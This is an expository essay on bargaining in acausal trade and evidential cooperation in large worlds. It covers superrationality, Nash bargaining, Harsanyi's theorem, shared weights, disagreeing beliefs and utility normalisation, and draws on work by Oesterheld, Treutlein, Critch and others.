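# Bargaining among very many partners who can never interact

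## What does it mean to bargain with many partners one can never meet?

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who can neither affect nor contact one another. Each agent does something for the others' goals because it infers, from what it knows about how they reason, that they will do something for its own. Nothing enforces the deal. With two partners, the open question is how to split the gains. But people who take the idea seriously usually have in mind a universe with a vast number of civilisations, and so a vast number of partners who want different things. The terms of a deal among all of them are much harder to state.

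### From two copies of a program to a large universe

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Hofstadter (1985) gives in *Metamagical Themas*, two players each send in the word "cooperate" or "defect" without talking to each other. If both cooperate, they get three dollars each, and if both defect, they get one dollar each. If only one defects, the defector gets five dollars and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the textbook answer is to defect, but two players who both defect get one dollar each when they could have had three.

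Now suppose both players are copies of the same deterministic computer program, facing the same input. The copies cannot give different answers, so it is impossible for one to get five dollars and the other nothing. The remaining outcomes are three dollars each or one dollar each.

Decision theorists disagree over whether this is a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its action causes, and since neither copy can affect the other, each should still defect. Under evidential decision theory, an agent considers how things will probably turn out given that it acts in a certain way, and a copy's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other copy cooperates too. Acausal trade depends on evidential decision theory or one of several newer theories that also recommend cooperating here. This is a real drawback because most philosophers, and especially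 specialists in decision theory, seem to favor the causal theory, as even one of the main advocates of acausal cooperation concedes.

Hofstadter wanted to extend the argument from copies to people. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D as their single move against all nineteen others. Everyone would get 57 dollars if all chose C and 19 dollars if all chose D. He reasoned that if logic alone determines the answer, it must be the same for everybody, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either everyone would choose C or everyone would choose D, and the first pays more. He called a group of reasoners "superrational" if they all take into account that they belong to such a group.

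Fourteen of the friends defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated got 15 dollars each. Some of the six had not followed the argument either. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to be recorded in print as a defector. Superrationality did badly as a forecast of how clever people behave. The result leaves open whether the argument is sound for players who do know that they think alike.

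In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) doubts that people on Earth often meet that condition, because they differ too much and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He proposes applying the argument to the universe as a whole. If the universe is large enough, or if there are many universes, beings somewhere out of our reach think about such problems very much as we do, and some of them will want quite different things. Oesterheld called this form of acausal trade multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

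Partners who can never meet have something to offer each other mostly because of diminishing returns. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can add one more unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who care about art, science and happy lives. In a distant world, an agent who cares about art and interesting things already has plenty of both, but is surrounded by easily preventable misery. Each can do more for the other's values than for her own. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps too, and both are better off if each pursues a mixture of their goals than if each pursues only her own.

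The example also shows that the agents must care about what happens in places they will never see, be able to guess what others want, and make decisions in similar ways despite having different values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) challenges this last requirement. He argues that, on his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. If he is right, most of the partners an agent can count on to cooperate already share its values, so it has nothing to trade with them.

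### Similar reasoning or mutual simulation

An older picture of acausal trade involves no such similarity. Two parties, typically imagined as very advanced AI systems, simulate each other's decision procedures, and each confirms that the other will cooperate if and only if it does. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that published Oesterheld's paper, warned readers early against confusing this with ECL. In ECL, according to CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, nobody examines a particular partner's decision procedure. One's own decision takes the place of simulating everyone who decides in a relevantly similar way. This requires far less technology but a stronger assumption about similarity, since one decision has to stand in for those of agents with other goals in other circumstances.

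Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks there is no principled line between predicting the other agents and bargaining with them. Unless the others are exact copies, an agent has to work out what a similar mind would do in a similar situation, while that mind is trying to work out the same thing about the agent. The agent therefore cannot settle its beliefs about the others first and then choose. What it should believe about them may depend on how it has committed itself to respond to them, which makes its reasoning very close to negotiating in its head. This seems right, at least for the cases that matter here, where the agents have different values and resources and so, unlike exact copies, have something to negotiate.

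The literature on this subject is small. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* lists a wiki entry on it from 2012. In May and June 2017, Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* set out a simple model in which agents sit in separate rooms, each exists with some probability, and each can give up some of its own utility to raise that of others. Armstrong explicitly left aside infinite populations, how to weigh one utility function against another, and negotiation over the gains, and called a deal fair if both sides got the same benefit. Oesterheld's long paper of August 2017 addressed the weighing, proposing that all cooperators should maximise one impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Treutlein wrote the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL in 2018 and published it, after major edits, in 2023. Posts and papers have kept appearing since, but CLR's *Overview* of the field states that ECL is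 not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Treutlein borrows his tools from bargaining theory, and one of his examples introduces most of them. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility, no matter who spends it. An amount *r* spent on Bob's goals by either party gives him √(2*r*), so his returns diminish.

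A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Its scale and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 100, or adding 7 to each, does not change the preferences they describe. So an outcome that gives Alice 11 and Bob 4 does not show that Alice is doing better than Bob.

Each way of spending the 15 units gives a pair of utilities, one for each party, and the *feasible set* is the set of all these pairs. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The *disagreement point* is what the parties get if there is no deal. If each would then spend everything on its own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. A party's *gain* is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point.

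The disagreement point here is not Pareto optimal. Bob's last units do little for him and would do a good deal for Alice, while a first unit from her would do a lot for him. Many different deals would leave both of them better off, some kinder to Alice and some to Bob, and the parties need a way of picking one. The best-known is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains:

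$$\max_{x \in F,\; x \ge d}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - d_i)$$

Here *F* is the feasible set, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the utility of party *i* under the deal, *d<sub>i</sub>* is its utility at the disagreement point, and *n* is the number of parties. The condition *x* ≥ *d* means that nobody may end up worse off than without a deal. In the solution for Alice and Bob, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice ends up with about 11.31 and Bob with about 3.84, so their gains are roughly 1.31 and 0.68. The arbitrary choice of utility scales doesn't affect the solution, because multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 multiplies the product by 100 everywhere and leaves the maximum at the same deal.

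One more assumption does a great deal of work in what follows. Utilities are *additively separable* if a party's total utility is just the sum of what each agent separately contributes to it:

$$u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i,j}(a_j)$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the action of agent *j* and *u<sub>i,j</sub>* is what that action is worth to party *i*. Among people on Earth this would be a poor assumption, because the effect of what one person does usually depends on what others do. Between places that cannot interact it is much more natural, and very convenient: whoever wants to benefit a distant value system need not know what anybody else is doing about it.

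Still, the separability condition excludes some serious moral views. Someone who cares about the total happiness in the universe meets it, but someone who cares about the average does not, because the effect of adding one happy life then depends on how happy everyone else is. Values with diminishing returns meet the condition as long as the returns diminish separately within each world, as Bob's do. If Bob instead valued additional units of his favourite good less the more of it existed anywhere, his utility would no longer split into a part from Alice and a part from himself. Oesterheld gives the example of an agent who wants the universe to contain at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture, and has no use for a second. He suspects that most people who care about the whole universe have values that come close to separable. But a compromise that includes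 even a few parties with other values has to deal with the coordination problems they bring.

### Why bargaining theory, if nobody bargains

In ECL, an agent forms a belief about what others do if it acts in a given way, and then acts. No one makes offers or signs an agreement. Treutlein nevertheless gives two reasons for treating ECL as a bargaining problem, besides its similarity to simulated negotiation.

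The plainer one is that somebody has to choose the compromise. In Hofstadter's game, everyone has the same two options and the same payoffs, so "cooperate" is a complete instruction. But it leaves open how much Alice and Bob should each spend on whom.

The other reason is that similar minds are likely to find the same rules. Strangers who must coordinate without talking tend to look for an option that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. A careful reasoner elsewhere might also discover and adopt a rule that follows from a few simple axioms, such as that no gains go to waste or that relabelling the parties changes nothing. Treutlein also prefers solutions that economists on Earth have already found, since others are more likely to have found them too. He admits that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility with no equilibrium analysis behind it. It also relies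 on the strong assumption that alien economists would find the same solutions.

The weak spot in the analogy is the disagreement point. Different disagreement points give different deals, but it is unclear what "no deal" means when there are no talks to break down. The obvious reading is that everyone pursues their own goals. Another is that the disagreement point consists of threats, meaning fallback actions the parties choose to strengthen their position. Treutlein doubts that coercion has a place in ECL, but he leaves the matter open.

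### What many partners change

With two parties, each helps the other or there is no trade. With three, party 1 may be able to help only party 2, party 2 only party 3, and party 3 only party 1. Oesterheld has a version with six players in a ring who cannot talk to each other, and who each choose between two dollars for themselves and five dollars for the next player along. Everyone gets two dollars if all defect and five if all cooperate. Ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation in a ring only if the game were repeated, and then only precariously, because a favour has to pass through every other player before it comes back. In superrational cooperation, a player instead gives to its successor and takes this as evidence that its predecessor, who reasons the same way, gives too. The player it helps need not be able to help it back. So the terms of a many-party deal have to cover the population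 as a whole, and cannot be built up from separate two-party exchanges that are each fair.

Having many parties also makes partial deals possible. In the bargaining model, a single refusal sends everyone back to the disagreement point. A real group of a thousand could lose one member and carry on, or split into *coalitions*, subsets of the parties that make their own arrangements. Treutlein says that ECL is actually a coalitional game and that the bargaining model simplifies it.

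Nobody can list billions of strangers, so Treutlein sorts them into *types*, each defined by its values and by what it is in a position to do for each value system. In his model, everything an agent believes or does depends on types, not on named individuals. Each type needs a weight, or *measure*, such as its share of the population or the probability that a given stranger belongs to it. This raises a question that did not arise for Alice and Bob, which is whether a billion partners with identical values should have a billion times the say of one.

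Finally, each individual's contribution matters less as the number of parties grows. A party's expected utility in Treutlein's model has one term for what it produces for itself in its own universe and *n* − 1 terms for what the others produce for it, so when *n* is large, its own term hardly matters. Its direct effect on any partner's total is just as small, so any reason it has to contribute must come from the correlation between its decision and those of others. In the extreme case, a *continuum of players*, each individual has zero weight and only groups have any weight. Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents. He regards this as one of the more problematic parts of his model, because the universe that would make ECL most likely is infinite and probably contains a continuum of agents with a continuum of values.

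## Why would all partners maximise the same weighted sum?

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. The proposal makes two claims, that an agent who wants to take everybody's values into account should maximise a weighted sum of them, and that all agents should use the same weights. The first claim rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and the second on a more recent theorem by Treutlein.

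### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose an agent wants to rank outcomes on behalf of several parties. It also has to rank *lotteries*, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, since it rarely knows exactly what its actions will bring about. The theorem, which goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, puts two conditions on such a compromise. It must rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, as the parties themselves do. It must also respect unanimity: if every party likes one lottery at least as much as another, so must the compromise. Any compromise that meets both conditions is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

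$$u^* = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The weights can all be positive if the compromise must also strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever some party prefers it and no party prefers the other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have proved the theorem in other ways.

A small example shows why other compromises fail. Outcome A is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, outcome B is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and outcome C is worth 0.4 to each. One possible compromise values each outcome at the utility of whoever does worse in it, so A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 0.4. A coin toss between A and B then has an expected value of 0, and the compromise ranks C above the toss. But Alice and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Writing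 this compromise as a weighted sum requires a weight of −2 on each party and a constant of 2.

The general argument is geometric. A utility function is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, so we can draw it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per outcome. The weighted sums of the parties' arrows, with non-negative weights and any constant added, form a cone. If the compromise lies outside the cone, a flat surface through the origin separates the two. The direction at right angles to this surface, on the cone's side, describes a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. This shift leaves every party at least as well off in expectation, yet the compromise ranks the result lower. In the example, the shift takes probability away from C and divides it equally between A and B. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) also uses cones of utility functions and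 a separating surface.

The result is quite robust. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a compromise that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. The result is also demanding, because the weights must be the same in every state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes such aggregation as context-free. An agent that follows such a compromise may do more for Bob in a world where his goals are easier to achieve, but it cannot give them more weight there.

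One can still reject the theorem's premises. Suppose a single gift can go to Alice or to Bob, and the compromise regards the two outcomes as equally good. If it ranks lotteries by expected utility, it must regard tossing a coin for the gift as no better than giving it to Alice. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance. Anyone who agrees with him will want a compromise that does not maximise expected utility, and the theorem does not apply to such a compromise.

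### The open weights and the dispute over utilitarianism

A compromise with a weight of one million on Alice's utility and one on Bob's satisfies every condition of the theorem, and so does the reverse. Setting all weights to one would not help because, as *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out, one can absorb the weights into the utility functions and get an unweighted sum. Doubling Bob's weight is the same as doubling all of his utilities, and their scale was arbitrary. Equal weights therefore have a definite meaning only after someone has put the parties' utilities on a common scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but it needs further axioms.

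Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. They are constructed from a person's preferences over lotteries, and those preferences may reflect caution about risk as well as how good the outcomes are.

Harsanyi's sum of utilities can rank situations differently from total well-being. Suppose two people are each indifferent between a well-being level of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being then works as a utility function at these three levels, giving utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for well-being of 0, 25 and 100. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 whether one person is at 100 and the other at 0 or both are at 25. A utilitarian in the original sense would prefer the first situation,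 because total well-being is 100 there and 50 in the second.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while refusing to use the word, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". That doesn't really answer the objection. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, tries to give a better reply for him. The objection assumes an independent scale of well-being, on which the step from 25 to 100 really is three times the step from 0 to 25. Greaves tentatively concludes that when earlier utilitarians spoke of well-being, they had not settled which of several scales they meant. On this view, Harsanyi then chose one, and the dispute is about words. But she accepts a separate criticism, that his theorems establish at most *weighted* utilitarianism.

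The dispute about well-being matters less for acausal trade than for ethics. A partner judges a deal by its own preferences, including its attitude to risk, and the utilities in the theorem represent exactly those preferences. Partners who have no well-being, or don't care about it, can still trade. But the criticism that Greaves accepts applies in full, because the weights determine what each partner gets.

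### Why the weights have to be shared

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single compromise ranking, so a billion agents could each adopt a different weighted sum, perhaps because each gives its own values a little extra weight. Treutlein shows what goes wrong if they do.

In his model, agent *i* chooses a bundle of contributions from the set *F<sub>i</sub>* of bundles it can produce, where *x<sub>i,j</sub>* is what it contributes to party *j*. It chooses the bundle that maximises its own weighted sum, with the weight *μ<sub>i,j</sub>* on party *j*:

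$$\max_{x_i \in F_i}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mu_{i,j}\, x_{i,j}$$

Under Treutlein's Theorem 6, which assumes additively separable utilities, the totals are Pareto optimal if all agents use the same positive weights. They are not Pareto optimal if any two agents use different weights and the boundaries of the sets *F<sub>i</sub>* are smooth. Only the ratios between an agent's weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change which choice maximises the weighted sum.

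The positive half follows from the fact that contributions add up. If each agent makes its own part of the weighted total as large as possible, the total for the whole population is as large as possible too. No change can then benefit one party without harming another, because such a change would raise the total. The separability assumption is essential. If one of the values is Oesterheld's wish for at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two agents with identical weights may both produce a proof, or each may leave it to the other.

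If agents maximise different weighted sums, they miss gains that both parties could have had. At any point on a smooth frontier, an agent can trade a little of one party's utility for a little of another's at a definite rate. An agent who maximises a weighted sum stops where this rate matches the ratio of its weights, so two agents with different weights stop at different rates. Both parties could then gain if each agent produced a little more of the utility for which it gives up less than the other agent does.

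Suppose two agents can each produce *x* for the first agent's values and *y* for the second's, in any combination with *x*² + *y*² = 1. If each serves only its own values, they produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), for totals of (1, 1). If each instead gives its own values a weight of 4 and the other's a weight of 3, the first agent produces (0.8, 0.6) and the second (0.6, 0.8), for totals of (1.4, 1.4).

That is much better, but still not Pareto optimal. At (0.8, 0.6), the first agent can give up 0.01 units of *x* to get about 0.013 units of *y*. The second agent can give up 0.01 units of *y* to get about 0.013 units of *x*. If both do so, each party's total rises by about 0.003. They can continue until both produce about (0.707, 0.707), the choice they would have made with common equal weights. The totals are then (1.414, 1.414).

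### How much disagreement costs

In this example, the agents capture about 97 percent of the possible gain without agreeing on the weights. Near the best point on a round frontier, moving along the frontier barely changes the total, so small disagreements lose little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the disagreement. If each agent weights itself 3 to 1, the totals fall to about 1.265, and the agents get less than two thirds of the possible gain.

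The shape of the frontier matters as much as the size of the disagreement. Suppose each agent can produce one unit for its own values, 1.2 units for the other's, or any linear mixture of the two. If each serves itself, the totals are (1, 1), and if they swap completely, the totals are (1.2, 1.2). With the same weights of 4 to 3 as before, an agent values its own unit at 4 and the 1.2 units for its partner at 3.6, so both serve themselves and the entire gain is lost. With weights of 11 to 10, the values are 11 and 12, so both swap completely and the disagreement does no harm. The end of a straight frontier is a corner, and Treutlein remarks that at such kinks agents can maximise slightly different sums and still reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Rough agreement on the weights is therefore good enough where returns diminish steadily, but where they hardly diminish, a modest disagreement can be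 harmless or eliminate the whole gain, depending on which side of a threshold it falls.

Simple selfishness is less of a problem when there are more agents. In a version of the round example with 100 agents and 100 different values, the squares of each agent's contributions add up to one. Each agent gets 1 if all of them serve only their own values, and 10 if all of them weight every value equally. If each agent gives its own values 4/3 times the weight of anyone else's, each still gets about 9.99, and with ten times the weight, each gets about 7.7. This favouritism distorts only one of each agent's hundred weights. A dispute about how to weigh everybody's values, such as whether common values should count for more than rare ones, distorts many weights at once and can do more damage.

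Sharing the weights also does not make a deal acceptable. A compromise that gives one party almost no weight may be Pareto optimal and still leave that party worse off than if it had never taken part. Where the joint frontier is flat, the weights do not determine the split, because every point on the flat stretch has the same weighted total. For reasons like these, Treutlein would first choose the outcome with a bargaining rule such as Nash's, then find the weights for which that outcome maximises the weighted sum. If the frontier is smooth at that point, there is only one such set of weights, up to scale.

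### Partners who believe different things

Everything so far assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, they can gain by making a bet, which no fixed weighted sum would produce.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

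A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot follow this policy. It gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below one third, and halves it in between. The colour makes no difference, because it affects neither party's utility. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these divisions tie, but however the robot chooses between them, one party still expects at most 20.

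What a Pareto optimal policy does maximise is a fixed weighted sum of *expected* utilities, each party's expectation being calculated from its own beliefs. Party *i*'s expected utility is made up of one term for each possible observation *o*: the probability *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) that the party gives to *o*, times the utility it expects if *o* occurs. Once the robot has observed *o*, only the terms for *o* still depend on what it does. So it should choose the action *a* that maximises

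$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_i(o)\; E_i[\,u_i \mid o, a\,]$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the original weight and *E<sub>i</sub>* is party *i*'s own expectation. In effect, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what then happened. If two parties start with equal weights and had given an observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights are now 3 to 1. If the same happens again, they are 9 to 1. In the cake example, a single look at a red cake makes them 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, easily enough for her to get all of it. If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

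Under any policy that doesn't give better predictors more influence over which *values* the machine serves, there is still a bet that both parties would like to make. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of this work, finds it a little counterintuitive that better predictions should bring this influence.

### Can the group have beliefs of its own?

Economists had met the same difficulty long before, when they tried to give a group one set of beliefs and one set of values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, required that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that it adopt any belief all members share, and that its decisions be Pareto optimal. A group can meet these conditions only by adopting the beliefs of a single member, a dictator. Mongin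 (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for preferences that combine a utility function with personal probabilities. Under weak versions of the unanimity condition and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules are possible, and under a strong version no rule is. There can be exceptions if the members' beliefs or utilities are suitably related. Critch's policy avoids the impossibility because it uses Alice's probabilities to evaluate her prospects and Bob's to evaluate his, without ever forming a group belief.

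Another way out is to deny that every unanimous preference deserves respect. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, no duel 0 and losing −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Gilboa et al. call this unanimity spurious and require the group to follow its members only where they agree on the probabilities. The group's utility function is then a linear combination of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a linear combination of theirs. With equal weights, the group would forbid the duel, since the two men's utilities would total −4 whoever won.

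*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) also requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Given this and some mild further conditions, the group must still combine its members' values linearly, but it must combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying powers of their probabilities instead of averaging them.

Even agreement on the probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", where people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose two coins have landed heads, and Alice has seen one and Bob the other. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that the coins match. If they could talk, they would be certain that the coins match.

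Acausal partners are in a similar position. They cannot pool their evidence, and much of their disagreement presumably comes from having seen different evidence. The duel is perhaps a weaker objection here than in politics, since each partner joins a deal only if it judges the deal to be good, and both gentlemen would agree to the duel. But a partner who knows that others have evidence it lacks should hesitate to bet against them.

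Critch's result avoids this problem by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs, have already taken them into account and still disagree. They also build a machine that keeps to the policy after one of them has lost the bet. A distant partner would have to guess what probability a stranger had given to what the partner now observes, and then hand over influence to that stranger with nothing to enforce the commitment. In Treutlein's model, agents can commit themselves and start from a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. He lists relaxing the common prior as an important task for future research.

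## How can the values of very different partners be put on one scale?

To maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions, all cooperators have to agree on the weights. Giving every function the same weight doesn't settle how to share things out unless the scale of each function is fixed. In an example by Oesterheld, people share strawberry and vanilla cake. One of them likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and another likes both equally. We can write their utilities as 4*s* + *v* and *s* + *v*, respectively, where *s* and *v* are the amounts of each flavour that the person eats. The sum is then largest if the first person gets all the strawberry, and it makes no difference who gets the vanilla. But 5*s* + 5*v* describes the second person's tastes equally well, and with this function the sum is largest if the second person gets everything.

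A *normalisation* is a rule for scaling each party's utility function so that a chosen feature, such as the distance between its highest and lowest values, is equally large for all parties.

### Equal ranges

The simplest rule is *range normalisation*, which sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - u_i^{\min}}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\min}}$$

Multiplying *u<sub>i</sub>* by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, so the arbitrary scale cancels. Economists call the sum of these normalised utilities *relative utilitarianism*.

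In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive this rule from weakened versions of a short list of plausible conditions set out by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet them all. One of these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of this condition that prevents the group's ranking from reflecting how strong its members' preferences are.

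Karni and Weymark (2024) give a more direct argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. Suppose Alice is indifferent between outcome X and a lottery that gives her a 70 percent chance of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. For outcome Y, the equivalent lottery has a 40 percent chance of her best outcome. Her preference for X over Y then has a strength of 0.3. If Bob prefers Y to X with the same strength and everyone else is indifferent between them, Karni and Weymark require the compromise to rank X and Y equally. By Harsanyi's theorem, the compromise is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, so moving from Y to X adds 0.3 times Alice's weight and subtracts 0.3 times Bob's. These cancel only if the weights are equal. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from axioms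 about how a planner trades one party's chance of its best outcome against another's.

The comparison depends on assuming that 0.3 for Alice is as much as 0.3 for Bob. Karni and Weymark say that this is a moral judgement, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, and they call their own arguments for the measure contentious. A planner who wants to treat citizens equally may well accept this assumption, but it is less clear why a trading partner should.

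Range normalisation also ignores everything between the best and the worst outcome. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about an outcome that is hardly ever attainable. Another agent sorts all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. Nearly every decision then matters far more to the second agent than to the first, so maximising the sum of their utilities nearly always favours the second. Range normalisation also can't be applied to a utility function with no upper limit, because there is no finite range to normalise.

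### Equal variance

*Variance normalisation* takes all the options into account. It subtracts a party's average utility and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its utilities are spread around that average:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \bar u_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose there are ten options. One party values five of them at 0 and five at 1. Another values one at 0, one at 1 and the other eight at 0.5. Both ranges are 1, so range normalisation treats the parties alike. Variance normalisation divides each party's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first party and about 0.22 for the second, so the ranges become 2 and about 4.5. The second party rarely has much at stake, but when it does, it now has more than twice the first party's influence.

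The main defence of this rule is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2020), which concentrates on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants theories she finds equally likely to have equal influence on her choice. In one example, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99 percent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and she gives 1 percent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolute theory as going from the best world to the worst is on the utilitarian one, and saving a family is a tiny fraction of that range. Equalizing the ranges therefore implies that Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her confidence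 in the absolute theory were only 0.000001 percent.

MacAskill and colleagues give two formal arguments for equal variance. One treats utility functions as points in a space with one dimension per option. A constant function, which gives every option the same value, cannot influence any decision, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest constant function. Ordinary straight-line distance makes this proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports range normalisation. They prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that this choice is not obviously correct.

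The other argument for variance normalisation is about voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the total weight will be divided among possible utility functions, and then add a tiny amount of weight to one of them. This may change which option wins. Variance normalisation makes the expected benefit of the extra weight the same for every function, counting both the chance of changing the decision and how much better the new choice is according to that function. If we equalise only the chance of changing the decision, we get a different rule, which equalises the average difference in utility between two randomly chosen options. Treutlein describes variance normalisation as giving everyone an equal chance of changing the decision, but that description fits the other rule better.

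Oesterheld considers variance normalisation a promising line of research for ECL but does not endorse it as the answer. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three authors, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense.

### The scale depends on the options

Dhillon and Mertens quote a remark by Arrow that explains why a neutral scale is so hard to find. If all we have is people's preferences, we can only learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another by comparing both with further options. So the choice of further options affects the answer, as in this example:

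| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −20 |

If only A, B and C are possible, both ranges are 10 and both standard deviations are about 4.1, and B has the largest sum under either rule. Adding D raises Bob's range to 30 and his standard deviation to about 11.3, while Alice's figures hardly change. A then has the largest sum under both rules. Nobody would choose D, which is no better than C for Alice and worse for Bob, but including it shrinks the differences between Bob's other options when his values are rescaled.

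If D had a probability of one in a million, it would barely affect Bob's standard deviation but would still triple his range. Variance normalisation is therefore less sensitive to very improbable options, but it needs a probability for every option.

MacAskill and colleagues reject normalising each party's values separately within each decision. When there are only two options, every party with a preference has one at the top of its scale and the other at the bottom, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. Such votes can lead to cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Normalising within each decision also prevents any decision from mattering more to one party than to another. They would rather fix the scales once, across all the decisions an agent might face, using the agent's *fundamental prior*, meaning the probabilities it would assign before seeing any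 evidence.

People may have different priors, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that anyone who combines several people's preferences has to assume a single set of probabilities. A planner can pick one, but partners who never communicate would each have to guess the same one, and those who guess differently will use different weights and miss some of the gains. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also states that no normalisation that produces Pareto optimal outcomes without a dictator can be independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. Lying is perhaps the smaller worry here, since distant partners have to infer each other's values and cannot ask about them.

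### When the compromise makes a partner worse off

Unlike a moral theory, a partner can decline a deal. An equal say may therefore be enough when Sophie weighs moral theories, but not when partners trade. Neither form of normalisation ensures that a deal is what bargaining theorists call *individually rational*, meaning that it leaves nobody worse off than no deal would.

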